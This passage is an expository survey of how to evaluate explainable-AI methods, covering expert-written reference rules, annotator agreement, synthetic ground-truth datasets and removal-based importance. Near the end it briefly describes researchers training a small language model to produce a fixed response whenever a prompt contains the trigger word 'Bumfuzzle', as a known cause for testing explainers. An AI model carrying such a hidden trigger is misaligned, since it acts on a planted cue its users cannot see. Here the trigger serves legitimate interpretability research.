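Možina and colleagues tried this on 2,400 claims for Bench-Capon's benefit. Without any explanations, the program learned six rules that were 99% accurate. They did not mention distance, covered only one of the ten possible pairs of missed contributions and wrongly refused everyone over 89. The expert's explanations then changed the rules as follows:

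| Explanation | Main change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Three contributions were missing | Two more rules about contributions |
| An in-patient's spouse lived too far away | A distance rule for in-patients appeared, and the false rule about age disappeared |
| Contributions were missing (three cases) | A different contribution rule |
| An out-patient's spouse lived too near | A distance rule for out-patients |

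That makes six explained cases, although the paper gives the total as seven. The final 11 rules misclassified one of 720 test claims. It came from an 84-year-old man who had missed his first and third contributions, a combination that no rule covered. The program had also learned a capital limit of 2,900 instead of 3,000 and a distance limit of 735 instead of 750.

None of the final rules mentions sex, although men qualify five years later than women. In the learning data, every man aged 60 to 64 who failed the age condition also failed another condition. The program could therefore classify them all correctly without using the men's age limit, so nothing prompted a question about it. An expert should check the finished list for missing conditions before anyone uses it as a reference.

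Možina reports in a doctoral dissertation on the method that false arguments did not reduce the quality of the learned model. But the program must include the expert's reasons in a rule, so a false reason could become part of the reference even if predictions remain accurate.

### Asking experts to rate rules that a machine found

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, had a program find the rules before any expert was involved. The program used the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients to produce 126 rules for predicting death in hospital. Each rule defined a group of patients by a few measurements, for example those over 75 with low blood pressure and a low consciousness score.

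Fifteen clinicians compared each group's measurements with those of all patients and rated the group's risk of death on a five-point scale. They did not see how many patients in the group had died. Rating all 126 rules took each clinician 41 minutes on average, or about ten hours for the whole panel.

Gennatas and colleagues ranked the groups by the clinicians' average rating and by the actual death rate. The two rankings broadly agreed, and the largest differences led the researchers to faults in the data. For example, staff could not assess the responsiveness of patients on breathing tubes, and the database gave these patients the lowest consciousness score. The clinicians took the score to mean the patients were gravely ill. In fact, 19% of the patients with tubes died, compared with 28% of the patients without tubes who had low scores.

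The clinicians were sometimes wrong too. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients in otherwise reasonable condition and underestimated the danger of high blood levels of urea or bilirubin. A disagreement between experts and data is therefore a reason to investigate both.

Discarding the rules with the largest disagreements improved predictions for later patients and for records that the hospital database had recoded. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made predictions worse, so strict approval can remove useful rules along with bad ones.

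This method cannot supply rules that the program did not find. Clinicians also rate the risk of a whole group, so their ratings do not show that they would accept every measurement in the rule as a reason. An evaluator who wants reference rules for explanations has to ask clinicians that separately.

### Building a structure with experts

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial. The European Court of Human Rights has decided what this means in practice over thousands of cases, so a formula based on the article alone would leave out most of the law. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon proposed a structured model for such cases in *An explainable approach to deducing outcomes in European Court of Human Rights* (2020) and described a larger version in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (2023).

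Their model is an abstract dialectical framework, a hierarchy of statements with the verdict at the top. Each statement has its own rule for acceptance, which depends only on the statements directly below it. The researchers used lawyers' guides to Article 6 to identify the main issues beneath the verdict, then divided each issue into factors until they reached questions that a lawyer familiar with the Convention and the case could answer with high confidence.

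For example, in the model, a trial counts as "fair and public" only if six narrower conditions hold. The trial must have been public, taken a reasonable time, and been heard by an independent and impartial tribunal. The parties must have had access to a court and equal rights, and the law must have been sufficiently certain.

The version that Steging, Renooij and Verheij use in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* has 5 issues, 14 intermediate factors and 32 base factors, which are yes/no questions about the facts. They say that legal experts helped create it. The 32 answers allow more than four billion combinations, so nobody can read through every case, although they could with Dutch tort law. An evaluator can instead compare the model with past decisions. Collenette and colleagues report that their tool matched 97% of the court's decisions on the first attempt.

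The verdict formula also needs checking. Steging and colleagues write:

Violation ⇔ I1 ∧ I2 ∧ I3 ∧ I4 ∧ I5

Collenette and colleagues explain that the court can find a violation if even one entitlement is missing. In their program, I3 is the issue of whether the trial was fair and public. If I3 has the same meaning in the formula, a fair and public trial would be necessary for a violation, which makes no sense. The verdicts "violation" and "no violation" may be swapped.

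A structure like this also needs expert help after the first draft. Atkinson, Collenette and Bench-Capon found that the questions in their earlier tool required a good deal of knowledge of the Convention. They used an experienced specialist's knowledge to add intermediate levels and find questions that suited the intended users. People must also assess the evidence and answer the questions. In *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had to train annotators before having them apply such a model to real cases.

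### Why writing a rule is stronger evidence than approving one

A rule that an expert writes without seeing a suggestion comes from the expert's own knowledge, whereas approval of a suggested rule shows only that the expert found it acceptable. Approval is quicker, and a suggestion may remind experts of conditions they would have forgotten to write down. But they may also accept a rule they would never have proposed.

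In *Reinforcement Logic Rule Learning for Temporal Point Processes* (2023), experts checked rules that a program had learned from intensive-care records, confirming some as clinically meaningful and slightly modifying others. These experts saw the program's conclusion in each rule. The clinicians in the study by Gennatas and colleagues had to estimate risk themselves, so their agreement with the data is stronger evidence than the experts' approval.

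*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a proposal can influence the person judging it. The experiment used 100 common-sense questions from two collections, each with the correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote arguments for and against every answer. People recruited online then gave 3,000 ratings of the answers' plausibility, from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). Palta and colleagues compared these with earlier ratings of the same answers without arguments.

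| Argument shown | Change for correct answers | Change for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

(Each cell gives the average change for the two collections of questions.)

Arguments for wrong answers made them seem almost half a point more plausible, and arguments against correct answers had a larger effect. Showing both sides did not restore the original ratings of correct answers. Even supporting arguments lowered those ratings, perhaps because arguing for something obvious made people doubt it.

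The raters were members of the public, not experts, and a rule shown without an argument may influence people less. Palta and colleagues suggest that persuasion could be a greater risk in technical fields, but also that factual evidence may constrain arguments more in science or law. The experiment doesn't show how often a lawyer would approve a bad rule, but it is a good reason to collect experts' own judgements before showing them a proposal.

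An evaluator can ask experts to explain a sample of cases before they see any rules. The evaluator can also mix altered rules into the list, such as a welfare rule with the in-patient and out-patient limits swapped. If experts approve 90% of the proposed rules but also 60% of the altered ones, their approval is weak evidence that the proposed rules are correct.

### Measuring how far experts agree

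When two experts provide reference reasons, the evaluator should measure how closely they agree. Simple percentages can mislead. Suppose lawyers A and B each mark the words that matter in a 100-word description of a case:

| | B marks the word | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A marks the word** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **A does not** | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 76 words, but 68 of those are words that neither marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

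κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.76. The expected agreement pₑ is the agreement they would reach if each marked 20 words at random. Both would mark a given word with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and neither would mark it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so pₑ = 0.68. This gives κ = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

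Real lawyers can agree as little as A and B do. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two experts in human rights law to read 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article an applicant said the state had violated, the experts predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. This produced 76 case-article pairs.

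The average kappa was 0.24, with a range from −0.03 to 0.56.

| Kappa | Usual description | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | No agreement | 3 |
| 0 to 0.2 | Slight | 22 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Fair | 38 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Moderate | 13 |

Some of the disagreement came from the way the researchers set the task. The experts knew that a complaint concerned Article 6, for example, but not which of its several parts. Their average kappa was 0.150 for Article 6 and 0.260 for the other articles. The experts were also not told which allegations were secondary. The court's database tends to leave out secondary allegations, and average kappa was 0.086 for allegations missing from the database, compared with 0.278 for the rest. The experts also agreed less on cases with more paragraphs of facts.

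Xu and colleagues also compared the experts' highlights with the words that most influenced several models, and found a kappa of only about 0.1. Reporting this figure alone would hide that the two experts had trouble agreeing with each other.

Even high agreement on highlighted words does not prove that experts share a rule. Xu and colleagues point out that two people can select the same words for different reasons. For example, two officers might both mark "74 miles" in a welfare claim, one because the distance is too far for an in-patient and the other because it is far enough for an out-patient.

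### What to do with disagreement

The right response to disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. Xu and colleagues distinguish problems in the material, such as ambiguous law, unclear writing and missing context, from differences between annotators, such as mistakes, personal judgement and changes of view over time. An evaluator can correct a mistake or supply missing context, but ambiguous law may have no single right answer.

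Discussion helps experts correct mistakes and misunderstandings. Xu and colleagues used ten pilot cases to coordinate the experts and improve their instructions before the main study. The evaluator should save each expert's original answer before the discussion begins, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the experts agreed independently or one persuaded the other.

A majority vote is quicker and removes isolated mistakes, but it also removes minority views. Voting on each item separately can produce a reason that no expert gave. If one expert names age and distance, another age and capital, and a third distance and capital, each item gets two votes, so the majority reason contains all three items although each expert named only two.

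The evaluator can also keep every view. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, compared ways of doing this for hate speech, where people often disagree about what is offensive and why. In one English post, three annotators marked different words as their reasons:

| Word | Annotators who marked it | Majority | Union | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration | 3 of 3 | Included | Included | 1.00 |
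| illegal | 2 of 3 | Included | Included | 0.67 |
| idiot | 1 of 3 | Left out | Included | 0.33 |

The union includes every word that any annotator marked. The graded version scores each word by the share of annotators who marked it. Only one annotator marked "idiot", and that annotator had labelled the post offensive, while the other two had labelled it hate speech. The majority version leaves out "idiot" and so loses part of the reasoning behind the offensive label.

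Muscato and colleagues trained models with these versions on an English and a Portuguese dataset. They measured agreement between annotators' reasons with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and works with more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.49 for the English data and 0.62 for the Portuguese. With one training method, graded reasons gave a better word-overlap score than majority reasons in English (0.681 against 0.651) but a worse one in Portuguese (0.655 against 0.745).

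These results fit the idea that graded reasons help most when people disagree more, but two datasets are too few to establish it. On another overlap measure for the English data, the best model had been trained with randomly chosen words as its reasons, so small differences between the scores deserve little weight.

Ratings can keep disagreement in a simpler form. Gennatas and colleagues averaged the clinicians' ratings of each rule but also recorded their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings varied. One version of their method gives a rule a penalty based on:

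difference between the clinicians' ranking and the data's ranking / standard deviation of the ratings

If the rankings differ by 40 places, the result is 80 when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 40 when it is 1, so the clinicians' objection to a rule counts for more when they agree with one another.

Experts who discuss a settled rule, such as the welfare benefit, should normally reach one answer, because they can check the text. For a disputed legal standard, the evaluator should keep the experts' separate answers and report how an explanation scores against each. A majority vote suits large sets of routine cases in which most disagreements come from careless mistakes.

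### Terms that a rule leaves open

Experts can agree on the wording of a rule and still disagree about whether it applies. A term has open texture if the rule leaves its application to some cases unsettled. Collenette and colleagues give the example of the UK's Theft Act 1968, under which a thief "dishonestly appropriates property belonging to another". The Act defines these words, but its definitions contain other words that need interpretation, and where it gives no further definition, the courts have to decide.

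Formalisation can hide this problem. The Dutch tort formula turns the violation of an unwritten rule of proper social conduct into a single yes/no input. It specifies what follows from a "yes" but includes no criteria for choosing that answer. In synthetic data, a program fills in the answer. In real cases, two lawyers may answer differently and therefore reach different verdicts, even though both accept the formula.

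An evaluator can replace an open term with something measurable. Možina and colleagues give the example of officials treating "elderly" as "aged over 65", and note that such decisions are common in administrative law. The new rule is easier to test, but it contains a choice that the original rule did not make, so an expert should approve that choice separately.

Past decisions can also narrow an open term. Collenette and colleagues describe a US trade secrets case about whether a company's secret was "readily ascertainable", meaning that others could easily work it out. Someone had spent more than 2,000 hours trying to copy the process without getting a fully working product, and the court held that the secret was not readily ascertainable. Later courts can compare their cases with that figure, but a case involving 500 hours would still be arguable. If experts cannot settle such cases, the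 evaluator should leave them out of the main score or accept more than one answer.

### Rules that change

Reference rules can also go out of date. Steging and colleagues note that a case the human rights court treated as a violation twenty years ago might not be one today. Comparing an old decision with the current rules could make a correct explanation look wrong.

Collenette and colleagues cite JURI Says, a system that learns from the court's past decisions to predict new ones. Its originally reported accuracy was 70% to 85%, but its accuracy over the most recent year was 55.9%. They see the decline as a sign that old cases are difficult to use when the law keeps changing, although the figure does not separate the effect of legal change from other causes.

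Later changes can also make a question easier to answer. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the two lawyers agreed more on cases that had divided the judges than on unanimous ones (average kappa 0.344 versus 0.218). Xu and colleagues suggest that later decisions may have settled the issues by the time the lawyers read the cases.

A modular structure makes the rules easier to update. In the Article 6 model, a new decision about access to lawyers changes only the rule for that statement. The evaluator should still rerun old test cases, because a changed answer lower in the structure can alter the verdict at the top.

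### What to record with each rule

A reference rule needs enough documentation for another person to apply it in the same way, including how to treat missing facts, which are easy to overlook. For example, if nobody knows whether a driver was justified in violating someone's right, the driver may have to repair the damage when the default is "not justified", whereas that violation creates no duty when the default is "justified". Collenette and colleagues set such defaults by the burden of proof, so a statement counts as false if the party who has to prove it cannot do so.

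The table shows what an evaluator could record for c3, the condition on unlawful acts in Dutch tort law.

| Item | Entry for c3 |
|---|---|
| Source | Article 6:162(2) of the Dutch civil code, with the translation and the version of the formula |
| Date | The period for which the wording and its interpretation apply, and the date of the last check |
| Scope | Whether an act is unlawful, but not whether the person is answerable for it |
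| Exceptions | A ground of justification, with a decision on whether it covers unwritten rules |
| Open terms | "Proper social conduct", with the decisions or guidance that annotators should follow |
| Default for missing facts | For example, no justification unless the person who committed the act proves one |
| Approval | The names and fields of the experts, whether they wrote the rule or approved a draft, and any disagreement that remains |

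## Building test data from known rules

In many real domains nobody knows the whole rule, so experts cannot supply it. Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, show the problem with a well-known dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, which lists 22 traits of each mushroom, such as odour and cap colour, and whether it is poisonous. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and it separated poisonous from edible mushrooms very well. LIME and SHAP disagreed on the most important trait for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, and on the two most important traits for 2,744. The dataset does not record which traits make a mushroom poisonous, so nobody can use it to check either explanation.

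An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing the rule first and using it to label the cases. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) describes such a benchmark as a set of synthetic inputs X, a function F, and the outputs Y of applying F to X. In one example, the inputs are pictures of circles and squares, and the label depends on which shape covers more area.

### Constructing a dataset step by step

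The first step is to choose a rule for which the inputs that determine the label vary from example to example. Yalcin and colleagues use a grammar, a set of rules for building strings from smaller pieces. In their small example, each string consists of four pairs of digits, and it is positive if the same pair occurs at least three times. The string 11000000 is positive because its last six digits are three 00 pairs. The string 11000110 is negative because no pair repeats. In other positive strings, the digits that determine the label can be in different positions.

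Next come the inputs and their ranges. Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, built a small loan dataset with three inputs, each with four levels:

- x₁ is the applicant's job, from 2 (no job) to 5 (more than three years in the job).
- x₂ is the credit score, from 0 (lowest) to 3 (highest).
- x₃ is the share of income that goes on debt payments, from 0 (under 25%) to 3 (over 75%).

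An applicant gets the loan if this score is at least 32:

score = 8(x₁ − 2)² + 3x₂³ − x₃⁴ + 4, for applicants with a job

score = 3x₂³ + x₃⁴ + 12, for applicants without one

The levels allow 64 combinations, and Amiri and colleagues discarded ten as unrealistic. The formula also needs to be checked for realism. In the second line, x₃⁴ has a plus sign, so heavier debts raise the score of someone without a job. An unemployed applicant with the lowest credit score gets 12 points with the lightest debts and is refused the loan, but gets 93 with the heaviest and receives it. The ten discarded combinations may have included such cases, but the published formula still approves them.

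Ranges also determine whether the classes overlap. For a larger dataset about travel, Amiri and colleagues made ten classes by altering one energy-use formula in ten ways. Their network reached only 82% accuracy, which they attribute to overlap between the classes. When two classes can produce the same inputs, there is no single correct label or reason for those inputs.

The evaluator should then add irrelevant inputs. All three loan inputs affect the decision, so the test cannot catch an explainer that names an irrelevant one. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures composed from 16 invented objects with names such as Alorn and Krad. Twelve of the objects occur in the rules for classifying a picture, and the other four have no effect on the class.

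Labels need balancing too. The grammar in the small example can produce 128 strings of eight digits, of which only 20 (16%) are positive. A model that classified every string as negative would be right 84% of the time, so the generator has to select more positive strings than random sampling would.

Even when a dataset's classes are balanced, the rules behind the labels may not be. Mirhaji and colleagues gave each class two rules. In one class, the first rule applied to 33, 44 or 62 of the 100 test pictures, depending on the version of the dataset. An explainer that always named this rule would have looked almost twice as good on the version with 62 as on the version with 33. The welfare data raise the same issue, since the way they are generated determines which conditions the ineligible claimants fail.

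Finally, the evaluator has to mark the reason for each label. This is easy for 11000000 but harder for 00000000, which contains four copies of 00 although three are enough. The generator marks all eight digits as the reason, even though any three of the pairs would guarantee a positive label. It marks no reason for negative strings, because Yalcin and colleagues regard them as lacking the features that would make them positive. They score explanations only for positive strings that the model classifies correctly. A similar test of the welfare network would leave out every refusal, although refused claimants are the most likely to ask for a reason.

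### Five designs

A model trained on generated data may not learn the rule that produced them. In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2020) avoids this problem by generating the classifier itself, which needs no training and whose reason for each decision is known by design. Many earlier tests checked only whether an explainer reproduced a classifier's decisions, but Guidotti objects that an explanation can lead to the same decision for a different reason. The teex software library, described in *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, generates artificial inputs for Guidotti's classifiers and returns them with labels and reference explanations.

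In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) build neural networks by hand, setting the connection strengths so that each network computes a known function. Each network tests one kind of behaviour. In one, an input of zero affects the output, as a heart rate of zero would in a medical model. An explainer that multiplies by the input's value will miss this effect.

| Design | Fixed by construction | Assumed |
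|---|---|---|
| Equations (Amiri and colleagues) | The formula behind each class | The network learned the formula, and a linear approximation to the data gives the right reasons |
| Strings from a grammar (Yalcin and colleagues) | The label, and the digits that count as the reason for a positive label | The model uses those digits |
| Rule-based classifiers (Guidotti) | The model and its reason for each decision | Results carry over to trained models |
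| Hand-built networks (Lee and colleagues) | The network's whole calculation | The definition of importance is suitable, and results carry over to trained networks |
| Composed pictures (Mirhaji and colleagues) | The objects in each picture and the one rule they satisfy | The model recognises the objects and does not use the background |

A formula with powers in it does not directly provide the coefficients that LIME reports, so Amiri and colleagues obtain reference coefficients by fitting a linear formula to the data points most similar to the case, in the same way as LIME. The reference therefore depends on LIME's settings. With only five points per case, many reference coefficients were zero, and LIME's average closeness to the reference was 0.60, compared with 0.41 for 50 points. Amiri and colleagues conclude that the higher figure is an artefact of the zeros. With 25 points, LIME put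 all three loan inputs in the reference order in 18% of cases, close to the one in six expected from random ordering. An explainer with a different output format would need a different reference, so this design is poorly suited to comparing explainers.

On the strings, SHAP was more accurate than LIME in every comparison, by 26% to 49% on average. Both explainers did better when the random forest classified the strings better (correlations of 0.62 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME). This would be expected if some of the apparent explanation errors were the forest's errors, since the reference describes the strings, not the forest.

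A rule-based classifier removes that doubt and allows a stricter test. In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022), an explainer has to recover the classifier's exact rule. An answer fails if it includes an unnecessary condition or omits a necessary one. The tests used 1,000 artificial rules for a credit dataset, with two, four, six or eight conditions. The explainer GeneticRule always found the exact rule when there were few conditions, but with eight, 11% of its answers were inconsistent with the classifier.

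According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Guidotti's design can test only explainers that work from inputs and outputs, such as LIME, because a rule-based classifier has no learned internal structure for other explainers to examine. Hand-built networks do not have this restriction. Using them, Lee and colleagues found a programming fault in a widely used version of DeepLIFT, an explainer that works back through a network's layers. Its error on one hand-built network was 62.9 and fell to zero after they corrected the calculation. On a trained network for the same task, the faulty version's error was only 0.002, so testing only trained networks would have missed the fault.

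The composed pictures have the most elaborate rules. One rule for the class "Kallow" is:

(Alorn ∨ Vornex) ∧ (Frib ∨ Voop) ∧ ¬Krad ∧ ¬Zandool ∧ ¬Heffix ∧ ¬Sorbax

There are six rules for three classes, and every picture satisfies exactly one rule. Mirhaji and colleagues used the pictures to test FLUENT, a system that detects the objects and selects the best-supported rule as the explanation. With one image network, the classifier chose the right class for only 39% of pictures, but FLUENT selected the right rule for 70%. The selected rules cannot all be the classifier's reasons, since many of them lead to a different class than the classifier chose. Mirhaji and colleagues state that FLUENT does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning.

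### One reference for every case, or one for each

A global reference gives an input the same importance in every case, while a local reference gives its importance in one particular case. The difference is visible in a function of three inputs that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take from earlier work by Cortez and Embrechts:

s(x) = 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

Each input lies between 0 and 1, and a case is positive if s(x) is greater than 0.6. Each term rises from 0 to its full weight, steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

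The global reference is the list of weights. One possible local reference for an input is how much s(x) falls when that input is set to 0. The table compares the two references for two positive cases, A = (0.3, 1, 1) and B = (1, 0.5, 0.5).

| Reference | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global: the weights | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Local: case A | 0.227 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Local: case B | 0.500 | 0.177 | 0.088 |

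In case A, x₂ contributes more than x₁. An explainer that reported this correctly would score lower against the global reference, which always ranks x₁ first.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues find this weakness in several earlier benchmarks for tabular data, and it persists in *IMEX* (Massi, 2026), which tests an explainer on invented customer data. When the task is to predict spending on promotions, the reference marks household size, number of purchases and total spending as relevant for every customer, and age as irrelevant. But Massi also built conditional relationships into the datasets, so an input may matter for some customers and not for others. The reference cannot record this difference because it is a single row of ones and zeros applied to every customer.

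### Measuring importance by removing parts

Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Akhavan Rahnama notes that anyone who already knew the true reasons for a model's outputs would not need an explainer. Intervention partly avoids this problem, because measuring the effect of changing an input does not require understanding the model.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures by Hesse and colleagues. Each bird has six parts: beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body. The combination of parts determines which of 50 classes the bird belongs to. A part's importance is the model's output with the part minus its output without the part, the same subtraction as for a single feature. Removing a part reveals the background behind it. Every pixel of a part gets the same importance.

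Many explainers also remove parts of an image, but with ordinary photographs this produces images unlike the training data. The FunnyBirds training set includes birds with one or more parts missing, so an image of a bird without wings resembles the training data. The resulting reference describes the model's behaviour, whether or not the model has learned the intended rule.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted this method to three kinds of data:

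- For binary images, they turned the birds into white silhouettes on black. Birds that differed only in colour became identical, which reduced the number of classes from 50 to 47.
- For time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded the distance from its centre at up to 1,251 points. To remove a part, they deleted it from the picture and traced the outline again, keeping the original centre.
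- For tabular data, they used the function of three inputs above. Each input can take 101 values from 0 to 1, and an intervention lowers one input by a single step of 0.01.

The tabular intervention needs no "missing" value, and the altered case always stays within the permitted range. However, the grid has only 101³ = 1,030,301 different cases and the dataset has about 4 million, so the dataset must contain many repeats.

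Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of data. The models' F1 scores, which account for both false positives and false negatives and have a maximum of 1, were 0.89 for images, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tabular data. They argue that the low score for time series does not invalidate the test, because the reference comes from the model's own outputs. This is right for a test of faithfulness, but such a reference cannot be used to judge whether the model is sound.

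They tested nine explainers, counting two versions of T-SHAP, which adapts SHAP to time series. The table gives two of their measures. Similarity is 1 when an explanation distributes importance exactly as the reference does. AUC measures how well an explanation separates important places from randomly chosen ones, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Explainer | Images: similarity | Images: AUC | Time series: similarity | Time series: AUC | Tabular: similarity |
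|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | – |
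| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 |

(A dash means that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did not report the combination.)

On images, LIME has the lowest similarity and the highest AUC. It divides the picture into patches, which helps it separate the bird from the background, but it gives the wrong amounts of importance to the bird's parts. LIME also ranks first on a third measure, KL divergence. The similarity scores vary so much from picture to picture (standard deviations of about 0.4 for several explainers) that the small gaps between the explainers' averages mean little.

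RISE, which hides random sections of the input, did best on time series on all three measures. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only inputs and outputs, did worst. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it failed because it treated each of the many points as an independent feature, although neighbouring points depend on one another. No explainer did well on all three kinds of data.

### Where the removal method goes wrong

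Removing one part at a time fails when either of two parts would be enough. Suppose a model outputs 1 for "answerable" and 0 otherwise, and exactly follows the Dutch tort condition on answerability, leaving out common opinion:

f = fault ∨ responsible by law

For a driver who was at fault and is also responsible by law, f = 1. Removing either fact alone leaves f at 1, so each fact gets 1 − 1 = 0. This reference therefore assigns no importance to either fact, although the driver would not be answerable if both were absent.

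Lee and colleagues use a different definition for such rules. They change all the inputs that would have to change to reverse the output, then divide the effect equally among them.

| Facts | Removing one at a time (fault, law) | Sharing the credit (fault, law) |
|---|---|---|
| At fault only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Responsible by law only | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |

(Lee and colleagues use outputs of −1 and 1, which doubles the figures for shared credit.)

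If the rule uses "and" instead of "or", removing either fact changes the output from 1 to 0, so each fact gets full credit and the total is 2. Lee and colleagues provide references for "and" and "or" separately, but not for longer formulas that combine them, because they found no satisfactory baseline. The complete tort formula is one of these longer formulas.

The same gap could affect the bird data. If a model can recognise a class from either the beak or the tail, removing only one of them will hardly change its score. An evaluator can look for such cases by also removing several parts at once. Six parts give only 15 pairs and 63 combinations in all, and the training data already include birds that lack several parts.

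The order of removal can matter as well. In one of Lee and colleagues' networks, a category determines the weight of a number. Suppose the output is 3x when c = 1 and x when c = 0, and take the case x = 2, c = 1, where the output is 6:

| Order | Importance of x | Importance of c |
|---|---|---|
| Set x to 0, then c | 6 | 0 |
| Set c to 0, then x | 2 | 4 |
| Average of the two orders | 4 | 2 |

Lee and colleagues' reference for this network uses the first order, so the category always gets zero, even though changing it alone would reduce the output from 6 to 2. Patient type has a similar role in the welfare rules. SHAP-style explainers average over the orders, so they cannot match this reference. One of them, Shapley value sampling, had an error of 0.073 on the hand-built network, while DeepLIFT had none. At least part of that error comes from the choice of order rather than a mistake about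 the network.

A reference can also favour an explainer that performs nearly the same operation. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower an input by 0.01, which is close to measuring the slope of the output. Gradient, which measures exactly that slope, scored 0.980 on this data but 0.378 on images, where the reference removes whole parts. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP compared each tabular input with 0 and scored between 0.60 and 0.64.

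Applying both operations to s(x) shows how far apart they can be:

| Case and operation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: set to 0 | 0.227 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| A: lower by 0.01 | 0.00703 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 |
| B: set to 0 | 0.500 | 0.177 | 0.088 |
| B: lower by 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.00280 | 0.00140 |

In case B, x₁ supplies about two-thirds of the total, but the one-step reference ranks it as the least important input because its curve is flat at 1. An explanation that correctly gave each input's contribution relative to 0 would have a similarity of only 0.38 in case A and 0.36 in case B. Gradient's high score therefore shows that it measures the same thing as this reference, not that it is the best explainer for finding what an input contributed. An evaluator can reduce this problem by reporting results for two references based on different operations.

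### From generated rules to real domains

Generated data usually have independent inputs, complete rules and no labeling errors. Inputs in real data are often correlated, so a model can use one in place of another. Correlation also lets a model use a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the label but helps cancel noise in an input that is related to the label.

Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds and counted the importance that fell on the shape as correct. When shapes and backgrounds were independent, DeepLIFT put 94% of the importance on the shape for one type of network. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the figure fell to 52%. The network had learned to use the background, so a faithful explainer should have assigned importance to it. The reference recorded what the designers wanted the network to use, which matched the network's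 behaviour only in the dataset without this correlation.

Making a model's behaviour predictable can also make the model less realistic. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". An explainer that removes one word at a time scored 0.078 for identifying the word as the cause. It scored 1.000 on a second version trained more aggressively to respond to the word. But the second version had lost much of its general ability. It solved 8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 51% for the first.

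Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT on photographs of bees and on composed pictures. The table shows how often FLUENT selected the reference rule with four pretrained image networks.

| Image network | Composed pictures | Bee photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 87.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 96.7% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B | 94.7% | 98.2% |

The network with the best result on the composed pictures had the worst result of the four on the bees. On the composed pictures, FLUENT's rules implied the correct class more often than weak classifiers did, but for all 12 networks tested on the bees, they did so less often than the classifier. One problem with the bee results is that every bee in a class has the same list of traits, whether or not those traits are visible in the photograph. Another is that all 600 test photographs also appear in the data used to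 estimate the classifier's error rates. The comparison can show that a ranking changed, but not whether realism caused the change.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that success on hand-built networks does not guarantee success in practice. But they argue that only such networks make it certain that a model behaves as expected, and that interactions and conflicts between inputs also occur in medicine and finance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recommend using synthetic tests alongside tests on real applications.

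Failure on a simple rule is therefore more informative than success, which only justifies moving on to a harder test. If an explainer cannot find the reason for a prediction when the model is known, the inputs are clean and the definition of importance suits the explainer, there is little basis for trusting it on a hospital's records. Such failures are common. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) tested many explainers on three non-linear classification tasks with known important features, and popular ones often did not significantly outperform random guesses or simple edge detection.

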